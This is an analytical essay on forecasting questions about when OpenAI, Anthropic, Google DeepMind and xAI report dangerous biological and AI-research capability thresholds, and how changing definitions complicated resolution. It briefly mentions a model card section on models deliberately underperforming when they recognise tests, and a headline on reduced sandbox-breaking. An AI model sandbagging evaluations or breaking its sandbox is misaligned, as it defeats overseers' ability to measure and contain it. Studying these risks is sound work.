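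OpenAI warned that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. That is a good reason for precaution, but it also makes the rating hard to use as a measurement, because a company that expects its tests to miss some ability has to judge for itself how much they missed.

### The survey and the framework that changed under it

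Binksmith and his co-authors wrote the survey for AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to Epoch AI's later review of the results, the organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter. Almost three-quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not inclined to expect slow progress.

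Four of the questions used OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. Under that policy OpenAI scored its models in four areas of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. The survey asked whether a pre-mitigation score would exceed that of o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had released in September 2024:

| Area | Starting level | Level asked about | Median forecast | Result |
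|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | N/A |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |

The starting levels in this table come from Epoch AI. In their update of May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues instead have o1-preview starting at Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity. They seem to have swapped the two, because their own questions are about Medium on cybersecurity and High on CBRN, which makes sense only if cybersecurity started at Low and CBRN at Medium. OpenAI's wording confirms the Medium level for biology. As quoted in the forecasting question *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?*, OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which "meets our medium risk threshold". The error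 matters because a rise from Low to High within a year would have been two steps, and the survey question was about a rise of one.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with version 2, which keeps only the High and Critical levels and tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

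The questions about cybersecurity and autonomy could still be resolved because OpenAI had already rated Deep Research Medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium on autonomy. If those models had come out a few months later, the organisers would have had to resolve the questions under a policy with no Medium level.

OpenAI also changed its definition of High in biology. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached High on CBRN if it could enable an expert to develop "a novel threat vector" or enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Version 2 kept something close to the second criterion, for biology and chemistry only, and moved helping experts develop novel threats up to Critical.

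These changes make the definition of High narrower. A model that enables novices to create a known biological threat would meet the new definition and very probably the old one, since a biological threat is one kind of CBRN threat. But a model that helped experts design a new pathogen and gave little help to novices could have reached High under the 2023 framework and not under version 2. A High rating in biology from OpenAI was therefore good grounds for resolving the survey's question Yes, but the lack of one would have been weaker grounds for No.

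### Why the organisers could say Yes

On 8 May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the questions on CBRN and persuasion would both resolve as "ambiguous" (equivalent to N/A), because OpenAI now tracked CBRN differently and no longer tracked persuasion. They eventually changed CBRN to Yes but kept N/A for persuasion.

Eli Lifland made the decision. He writes in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method, and that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Some of his colleagues competed under their own names, and one finished tenth of 413. The organisers posted their reasoning with the survey's results. Epoch AI refers readers to that reasoning without repeating it, and instead discusses why the forecasts were too low.

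The change is defensible. Persuasion had no successor category, so OpenAI could no longer produce a report that would answer the question. CBRN had a partial successor, whose narrower definition makes a Yes fairly safe. The phrase "pre-mitigation" is also little obstacle, because OpenAI had tested versions of ChatGPT agent with their refusals removed.

OpenAI's hedged wording is a bigger difficulty. The survey asked whether OpenAI would report a system "as having" a High score, but in July the company said only that it would treat a launch as High. A strict resolver could have refused to count this, as some creators of Manifold markets did with Anthropic's activation. But the survey question was about the score OpenAI reports and did not require the company to be certain of it. Yes was probably the better reading, although a respondent in December 2024 could not have known that a precautionary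 rating would be enough.

If OpenAI had announced no High rating in 2025, the organisers' May position would have led to N/A. Combined with their later decision, this means that the question could resolve Yes or N/A after April, but not No. Under such a rule, the best forecast is close to 100% however unlikely the rating is, because forecasters are scored only if it happens. No respondent could take advantage of this because the survey had closed in January, but it would be a serious flaw on a platform where forecasters can keep updating.

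### What the resolver's choice did to the scores

The median forecast of 30% on CBRN gets a Brier score of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if the question resolves Yes, 0.30² = 0.09 if it resolves No, and no score if it resolves N/A. The forecast and the model's ability are the same in each case.

The effect is large in a set of only four questions. The median forecasts of 60% on cybersecurity and 65% on autonomy, both of which resolved Yes, score 0.16 and 0.1225. With CBRN and persuasion both excluded, the average is 0.141. Counting CBRN as Yes would raise the average to 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Counting it as No would lower the average to 0.124. Lifland's decision therefore determines whether the median forecaster looks well informed about OpenAI's ratings. The survey's leaderboard used another scoring method, with results from about −6 to 2, so these figures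 illustrate the effect and are not the respondents' actual scores.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on the Preparedness Framework questions. Three of these questions were scored and one was cancelled, so it would be hard to make a stronger claim about skill.

### Whether the forecasters were wrong about biology

Epoch AI thinks respondents' main mistake was to underestimate how much models would help non-experts create CBRN threats. It writes that this expectation "turned out wrong" because GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, "seems to have met this bar". Many respondents had also argued that AI would struggle to develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI agrees. Some expected OpenAI to under-report its scores, which could have lowered their forecasts.

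The threshold here is the old definition, that a model enables someone with basic training to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI's July announcement does not support the claim that a model had met it. The company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices, and the specialists it consulted had seen the clearest benefits for people with laboratory experience. The survey question could resolve Yes on a rating of this kind even if no novice could have done anything dangerous with the model.

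The July statement does not refute Epoch AI's claim about GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 was newer and may well have been more capable. But supporting that claim would require evidence that OpenAI did not have for ChatGPT agent, such as a trial in which novices with the model completed tasks that a comparison group could not. Epoch AI describes no such trial. A High rating for GPT-5.2 would not be enough, since OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July without establishing that it had the capability.

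A respondent who gave 30% might have believed both that a model was unlikely to give novices real help by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was unlikely to announce a High rating without proof. The Yes resolution shows that the second belief was wrong, or at least unlucky, but it is weak evidence about the first. Epoch AI is right to hedge with "seems", but its conclusion that respondents underestimated "CBRN risks" is still too broad, because the resolution shows only that they underestimated the chance of a High rating.

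### The Metaculus copy

The organisers also put the survey's questions on Metaculus, where the CBRN question had the same wording. The page for Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows only three followers and, on most questions, three to five forecasters.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 and was due to resolve on 1 January 2026. A copy from 8 July 2025 shows nine forecasters and a community prediction of 40%, with a range from 25% to 65%. OpenAI had said nearly three weeks earlier that it expected its upcoming models to reach High.

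Forty per cent looks low in those circumstances. Some forecasters may not have returned to the question after OpenAI's announcement, and others may have thought that the new framework made a Yes impossible. A low number is justified only if the forecaster expects the resolver to choose No. The risk of an N/A does not justify one, because a cancelled question does not hurt a forecaster's score.

The range may also explain why *AI and Biological Risk* gives 65% for this question. In the July copy, 65% is the top of the range, not the central forecast. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as High nine days after the copy was made, and the central forecast may instead have risen to 65% after that. Either way, 65% is not a safe estimate of what forecasters believed before the announcement.

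A copy of the Metaculus page from July 2026 shows that the forecast had fallen to 10%, from 40% a year earlier, and that the question was still unresolved more than six months after the scheduled date. An identically worded question in the survey had already resolved Yes. If Metaculus eventually resolves its question the same way, a forecast of 10% will score 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a forecast of 40%.

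The missing resolution should not count as a No. The Metaculus questions on cybersecurity and model autonomy from the same survey are both labeled "Resolved Yes". But another group, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, has its own copy of the cybersecurity question on Metaculus, and in June 2026 that copy was still unresolved at 90%. The two cybersecurity questions have the same wording and the same answer, but apparently someone had closed only one of them. The CBRN question may also be waiting for someone to close it, or its resolver may be unsure whether the new rating counts, and the 10% does not show which explanation is right.

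A later question fit OpenAI's new policy better. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and asked when OpenAI would report High and Critical levels of biological and chemical capability. In October, its only forecaster's prediction for High was still 14 April 2026, although OpenAI had announced its first High rating in July.

The forecaster may have forgotten about the question, but on a strict reading the July announcement would not count and April 2026 was still a possible answer. The title refers to when a system has "achieved" the level, and OpenAI had said only that it would treat ChatGPT agent as though it had. The question's writer had corrected the category that caused so much trouble in the survey, but did not specify whether a precautionary rating was enough.

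## Questions about the next threshold, whose definition changed while they were open

OpenAI replaced its framework once while forecasters waited for a High rating in biology. Anthropic changed the definition of its expert threshold twice in 2026 and gave up defining the safety level above ASL-3. Since June 2025 forecasters had been predicting when Anthropic would reach CBRN-4, the old expert threshold, and ASL-4, the safeguards it expected to attach to that threshold. Their questions still use those names, but Anthropic now judges its models against a threshold called CB-2. As of November 2026, it had not found that any model crossed CB-2.

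### Three forecasters and five traders

Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) opened on 25 June 2025, about a month after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Forecasters predict the date of the first report that a system has reached "CBRN risk level 4", and the question can stay open until 1 January 2036. In a copy of the page from November 2025, three forecasters had put the date at 16 October 2027, and nobody had commented.

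With so few participants, the estimate is weak evidence of what informed people believed. Metaculus also gives the question a "spot" score, which grades the forecast standing at a single moment, in this case 28 June 2025, three days after the question opened and eight months before Anthropic retired the threshold.

The Manifold market *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* takes its background and criteria from another Metaculus question and counts only what Anthropic reports. In a copy from December 2025, five traders had given ASL-4 a 6% chance of arriving before the first half of 2026, 20% before the first half of 2027, 50% before the first half of 2028 and 48% before the second half of 2028. The last two figures are inconsistent, because anything that happens before the first half of a year also happens before the second half. In a busy market, someone would have profited by correcting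 the error.

Read literally, "before the first half of 2028" means by the end of 2027, so the dates to which the two groups gave even odds were within three months of each other. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic expected ASL-4 safeguards to be required both for CBRN-4 and for AI R&D-5, a separate threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI development. A forecaster who gave even odds to CBRN-4 by October 2027 should therefore have given ASL-4 somewhat better odds by then, and even odds by an earlier date.

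The market's background text also attributes CBRN-4 to an October 2024 update. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic added that threshold on 31 March 2025. A resolver who checked the October policy would not find the definition.

### How CBRN-4 became CB-2

When these questions opened, Anthropic had specified almost nothing about ASL-4, so forecasters were predicting when it would reach a standard it had not yet written. In its March 2025 policy revision, Anthropic said it would explain the ASL-4 safeguards in a future update and dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance.

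Anthropic had not finished writing the standard for the next threshold when it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as matching capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It uses ASL labels only for safeguards it already has. For more capable models, it says what a developer should be able to argue about safety but does not set a fixed list of controls.

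In the post announcing the change, Anthropic said that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It also doubted that any developer could meet the strictest safeguards alone. It could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. That is a respectable reason for not defining ASL-4, but leaving it undefined removed the event that the Manifold traders were predicting.

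Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also contained a new expert threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company revised it on 26 May, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern", and kept the new wording in July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision among the changes since the previous report.

| | CBRN-4, March 2025 | Novel weapons, February 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2), since May 2026 |
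|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets help** | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| **Weapons** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological |
| **Kind of help** | "Substantially uplift" development, for example through novel designs, faster existing processes or much lower technical barriers | "Significantly help" to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design through to dissemination |
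| **Scale of harm** | Not specified | "Far beyond" Covid-19 | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| **Anthropic's planned safeguards** | ASL-4 expected | At least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | At least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |

The names changed too. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic called this danger "CB weapons threat model 2", and its later system cards use "CB-2". The threshold's title in the policy is "Novel chemical/biological weapons production".

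The last row of the table matters most for the ASL-4 market. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend protections roughly as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to brief policymakers on the most worrying threats. Security against well-resourced attackers, the closest remaining equivalent to the old idea of ASL-4, is among the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. The company could therefore announce that a model had crossed CB-2 and have no reason to mention ASL-4.

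### Whether CB-2 can stand in for CBRN-4

The resolver of the Metaculus question could accept CB-2 as a successor, cancel the question, or keep waiting for a report in the old terms, which Anthropic will probably never make. The choice depends on how much the two definitions overlap.

If a model cut the time a state laboratory needs to make a known nerve agent from two years to six months, it would probably have met CBRN-4, which covered "substantially accelerating existing processes". It would not meet CB-2, because the agent is not novel and the model has not replaced a rare specialist. A model that helped a state build nuclear weapons could also have met CBRN-4, but CB-2 does not cover nuclear weapons.

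A model that could stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists would meet CB-2. It would very likely meet CBRN-4 as well, because a moderately resourced state programme probably lacks such a specialist. The exception is a programme that already employs the specialists it needs, which would gain little from the model.

A report that a model has crossed CB-2 would therefore be good evidence that CBRN-4 has been reached, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it hasn't. OpenAI's narrower definition of High created the same imbalance in the AI Digest survey, but forecasters there only had to say whether the rating would come by a deadline, while the Metaculus forecasters have to name a date. If the resolver substitutes CB-2 for CBRN-4, the recorded date will tend to be too late, because a model could meet CBRN-4's broader definition months or years before another meets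 CB-2's narrower one.

The May revision is harder to describe as a tightening or a loosening. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise and excludes other ways of helping. He is right about that, but Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from "far beyond" Covid-19 to about as bad as Covid-19. A model that let a team design something as deadly as Covid-19 without a leading specialist would cross the May version but not the February one. Only the February version would cover a model that gave experts significant help with something far worse without replacing any of them. A question written in March 2026 that referred only to Anthropic's "novel weapons threshold" would therefore have changed meaning two months later, even though the threshold kept its title.

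### "CB-1 but not CB-2"

Anthropic has been fairly plain about the lower threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", a direct statement of the kind it avoided making about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. According to a news item carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's August Risk Report had similarly rated the risk from novel weapons as low while stressing substantial uncertainty.

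The fullest public account of how Anthropic reaches this judgement concerns the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The company also sells this model with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, under the name Claude Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* names three outside organisations that tested it before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

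For CB-2, Anthropic ran an exercise in which people worked with the model and submitted reports, which graders then scored. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
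| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The first result adds little to the second, though it sounds the most alarming. If the graders are right that the work would take 15 working days, or about 120 hours, it could not be done in 16 hours. Surprisingly, five participants did not call it impossible. Both figures are also opinions about what would have happened without the model, rather than measurements from a control group like the one in the Opus 4 trial.

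Taken at face value, the estimate of 15 days means the model made people about seven times faster, if they used the full 16 hours. That is a large gain, but CB-2 is about replacing people whom a team could not otherwise recruit. If a team could produce the same report by working three more weeks, the model has saved it time but has not supplied a missing specialist. This result would have been more awkward for Anthropic under the old definition, because CBRN-4 explicitly covered faster processes.

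The feasibility scores are the best argument for Anthropic's conclusion. To meet the CB-2 definition, a team must be able to take a weapon from design to dissemination, and the graders never gave a plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model, which cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. A world-leading specialist is valuable largely because they don't make those mistakes. But the participants also had trouble with the software, and Anthropic said that these problems did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. The same model might therefore have produced better reports in a better product.

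Mowshowitz agrees with the decision not to declare CB-2. He thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement put the model past the threshold. But he objects that Anthropic did not say in advance what result would have changed its mind: "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold." As he describes the process, the company collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and decides by feel. He doubts that this method would catch a real step change before it happened.

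Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. When it abandoned prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that such tests might miss new risks or be too conservative. The fivefold mark in the Opus 4 trial, which was apparently unreachable, gives that argument some support.

A bad mark that outsiders can criticise still seems better than none. For CB-2, a forecaster does not know which result to extrapolate. The graders' estimate rose by 79% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and another rise of that size would bring it to 27 working days. Nobody outside the company can say whether 27 days, or any number of days, would be enough while feasibility stays at 3.

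Forecasters also have few results to extrapolate from. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for relying on exercises that require many human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, the company had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 on 28 May 2026, two days after the current definition took effect. An automated test can run on every model, which would give forecasters a series of comparable scores. Exercises with expert teams are probably closer to the real question, but they are slow and produce only a few scores per model.

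### A threshold that the company met and no model did

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met a different threshold, for the automation of AI research. A prospectus is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the passage. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November it removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models,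 "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Mowshowitz quotes the same passage.

Anthropic did not name a model in the passage or say how much acceleration it expected, or when. It had written in the system card dated the day before that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a resolver who checked only the usual places would have missed the determination.

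The company could make such a statement because it had changed this definition too. In February 2026, the threshold applied once Anthropic determined that "a model" could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. The July version can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to accelerate progress further. The second way does not require any particular model to have done anything yet.

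Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of ordinary progress made in one year. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At double the rate, the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

This threshold has the kind of fixed number Mowshowitz wants for biology, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic could not rule out a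 factor of 2 and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. The fixed number helped by narrowing the disagreement to a few hundredths, but the estimates were so uncertain that someone still had to make a judgement. Anthropic ultimately relied on forecasts, and it has not published enough of them for outsiders to check.

The CB-2 definition covers systems that "can" replace scarce expertise and does not mention systems expected to do so. The same kind of declaration would therefore be harder to make in biology, though still possible. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover many models together, and the company has promised to discuss in them whether "we've crossed relevant thresholds". In a future report, Anthropic could state that it had crossed CB-2 without attributing this to one model.

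The November statement also makes the old ASL-4 market hard for its creator to resolve. Dramatic acceleration of AI development was the old AI R&D-5 threshold, which required at least ASL-4 security. The creator had promised criteria that followed the question's "intuitive spirit", so a trader could argue that Anthropic had now reported what used to mean ASL-4. Another trader could answer that Anthropic never used the term, and that expecting a capability is different from reaching it. The second argument is stronger, but the market's short text does not settle the matter. A Yes based on the first argument would have had nothing to do with biology.

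### The "ASL-4-equivalent" question

The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to write a question that would work with the new terms, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*. It resolves Yes if, by 21 May 2027, Anthropic formally and publicly states that a model crosses any "next-tier" threshold, or if Anthropic activates equivalent safeguards. The qualifying thresholds are CB-2, automated AI research, and Cyber Tier 2, Anthropic's label for models that can carry out novel cyberattacks entirely on their own.

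FutureSearch decided that the prospectus had not settled the question, because the criteria require a statement about a model. Anthropic had spoken only about the company, and its recent system cards placed current models below the threshold. FutureSearch read the criteria correctly, but the result is odd, because the prospectus contains a formal, public determination about a capability threshold, the first of the kind described in the title. Someone who read only the title would probably think that the question had been settled.

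FutureSearch nevertheless gives a 78% probability of Yes. It expects Anthropic to qualify by activating safeguards, and the criteria do not require Anthropic to name a model when it does so. The policy's measures for the AI-research threshold include ambitious security projects, comprehensive monitoring of the company's own AI development, and better methods of finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's roadmap targets 1 January 2027 for the monitoring and 15 January for a framework on the pace of AI development. The company could announce them in a new Risk Report due around February.

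The word "activation" is the weak point. FutureSearch writes that crossing the threshold "mandates" these measures, but Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". The company also started work on the measures before the threshold was crossed. It had launched the security projects by April 2026, according to its policy page. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, the company completed the goal of matching or beating its bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, for its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. Early completion supports FutureSearch's view that Anthropic will meet its dates, but it also suggests that the next tier may never have a distinct activation date. If finishing the jailbreak work did not count as activation, it is unclear why finishing the monitoring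 system would.

The 78% also contains very little information about biology. If a is the chance that Anthropic activates qualifying safeguards and b is the chance that it says a model has crossed one of the three thresholds, and if the two are independent, then

0.78 = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If b is 5%, a has to be about 77%, and if b is 30%, about 69%. The forecast fits either pair of values, and CB-2 accounts for only part of b. FutureSearch treats CB-2 as a secondary route and cites the judgement errors in the Mythos 5.2 exercise.

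"ASL-4-equivalent" is also FutureSearch's own category. Under the March 2025 policy, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were supposed to require ASL-4, but Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks and had only listed them as a capability to investigate that might call for ASL-3 safeguards. A Yes based on Cyber Tier 2 would therefore count as equivalent to ASL-4, although Anthropic had never linked the two.

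The 78% forecast seems reasonable or even low if the resolver accepts any new safeguard from the policy's list, but too high if Anthropic must say it has activated a higher tier. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk, noting that Anthropic might describe new measures as policy updates, may be more careful about liability as a public company, and could rename its tiers before the deadline. Renaming is plausible because Anthropic was already considering another update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the 2 November filing.

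## Developers that report differently, or not at all

The questions about CBRN-4 and ASL-4 ran into problems because they depended on one company's vocabulary. A question could instead ask whether "any leading developer" will report a model that has reached a dangerous level in biology. That question would still work if one company changed its policy, but it would resolve Yes as soon as the company most willing to report such a model did so.

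Suppose a forecaster gives one developer a 60% chance of reporting such a model within a year, and gives four others 10% each. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one report is

1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 74%

Without the first developer it would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The forecast is therefore mostly about one company's habits.

"Leading" also needs a definition. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* (November 2026) gives models' scores on an index of nine benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 59. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 50, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 46, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 34. If "leading" means within ten points of the top, Meta counts but Moonshot and xAI don't.

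### Google's early-warning mark

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026, according to its *Frontier safety* page. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then set each CCL at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so.

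Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it reaches the CCL. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL.

Google has one Critical Capability Level (CCL) for CBRN, called Uplift Level 1. In August 2025 it covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. This is close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's novice thresholds, although Google describes the actor by resources rather than training.

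On 1 August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a new model that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for this level. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model beat the best earlier Gemini model on each of the multiple-choice biology and chemistry tests that Google used as examples. Like Ho and Berg, Google treats such tests mainly as a way to rule out danger.

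Experts also graded the model's answers to open questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and found them often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models. Google concluded that Deep Think gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys", but that further study was needed to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. Google kept the details of its threat models secret, so outsiders cannot tell which stages it meant.

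This report should not count under criteria that require a model to have crossed a capability threshold. The best reason is that a model can evidently meet the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. According to the model card, Deep Think had also met the alert threshold in cybersecurity, where Google recorded the CCL as "not reached". For CBRN, Google's entry under "CCL reached?" was that more evaluation was needed.

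The answer would be different if the criteria accepted a statement that the company cannot rule out a crossing, or the use of precautionary safeguards. Google's call for further study amounts to such a statement, and Google added protections against misuse while it continued to study the model. Deep Think would also count as dangerous under the rule that Mowshowitz applied to Claude Opus 4. A question about security measures would have had no clear resolution date, because Google said that its existing security already matched the level its framework required for the CCL.

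A resolver who relied on the press could easily have reached the wrong answer. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" before explaining that it might have reached the early-warning threshold. Google uses "critical" for a different threshold, the Critical Capability Level.

### Google's reports in 2026

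Six months later, in February 2026, Google reported that a newer model was below the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) records the CBRN level as "CCL not reached". Google tested the model mainly in its Deep Think mode and found that it could give "highly accurate and actionable information" but did not provide novel or sufficiently complete and detailed instructions for critical stages.

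Google's models are unlikely to have become worse at biology in the meantime. The company had replaced its framework in September 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its CCL definitions. The February card refers to "low to medium resourced" attackers, while the 2025 definition covered only low-resourced ones. The tests may also have changed. The card contains no explanation of the difference, so a forecaster cannot tell how much of it comes from the model rather than from the definitions or tests.

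Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may also respond by "updating the alert threshold" if a model reaches it but still seems far from the CCL. This is reasonable when the warning comes too early, but it makes the threshold a poor basis for a question that stays open for years.

The April 2026 framework also introduced a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which covers less serious harm than the CCL:

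- **CBRN CCL:** gives low to medium resourced actors uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale".
- **CBRN TCL:** gives the same actors uplift that results in a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

A question written in 2025 about whether Google would report "a CBRN capability threshold" could therefore resolve Yes based on a level that did not exist when forecasters first answered it.

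Google came closer to reporting that a model had reached the CCL in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the summary of the company's safety report, in which Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biology. "Unmitigated" means before safeguards, like OpenAI's "pre-mitigation".

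Google hedged twice in this sentence, saying only that it could not rule out the model approaching a threshold, while OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they could not rule out a model having crossed one. Under criteria that accept "cannot rule out", the OpenAI and Anthropic statements count and Google's probably doesn't. Mowshowitz himself wrote that capabilities had improved, "potentially crossing key thresholds", which is a stronger claim than the one he quotes. He also found Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". A question should therefore require the resolver to use the report's wording, and preferably specify which part of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate CBRN assessments for the CCL and the TCL, and another part on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them.

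On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of Argon's successor. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it requires one only if the model is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google can therefore release a stronger version without a new judgement on biology, and a resolver would have to decide whether the old judgement still applies.

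Google makes all these judgements itself, and acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises the framework for its limited external accountability. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. If Google considered its safeguards adequate, that aim would not apply, and resolving a question would depend on what the company chose to publish.

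### xAI and Meta

xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit for releasing a model, which was that it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) follows that framework.

xAI's limit is a number, which is easier to check than a judgement about uplift, but it measures how often a model refuses requests, not what the model knows. A model with expert knowledge of virology passes if it refuses 97 requests in 100. The company can also lower the rate of answers without changing the model's knowledge. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding xAI's refusal policy to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, "greatly reduces" answers to harmful queries. If xAI announced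 that a model had exceeded the limit, this would be evidence of weak safeguards but little evidence of ability in biology, because a model that knows very little would also exceed it by trying to answer ten requests in 100.

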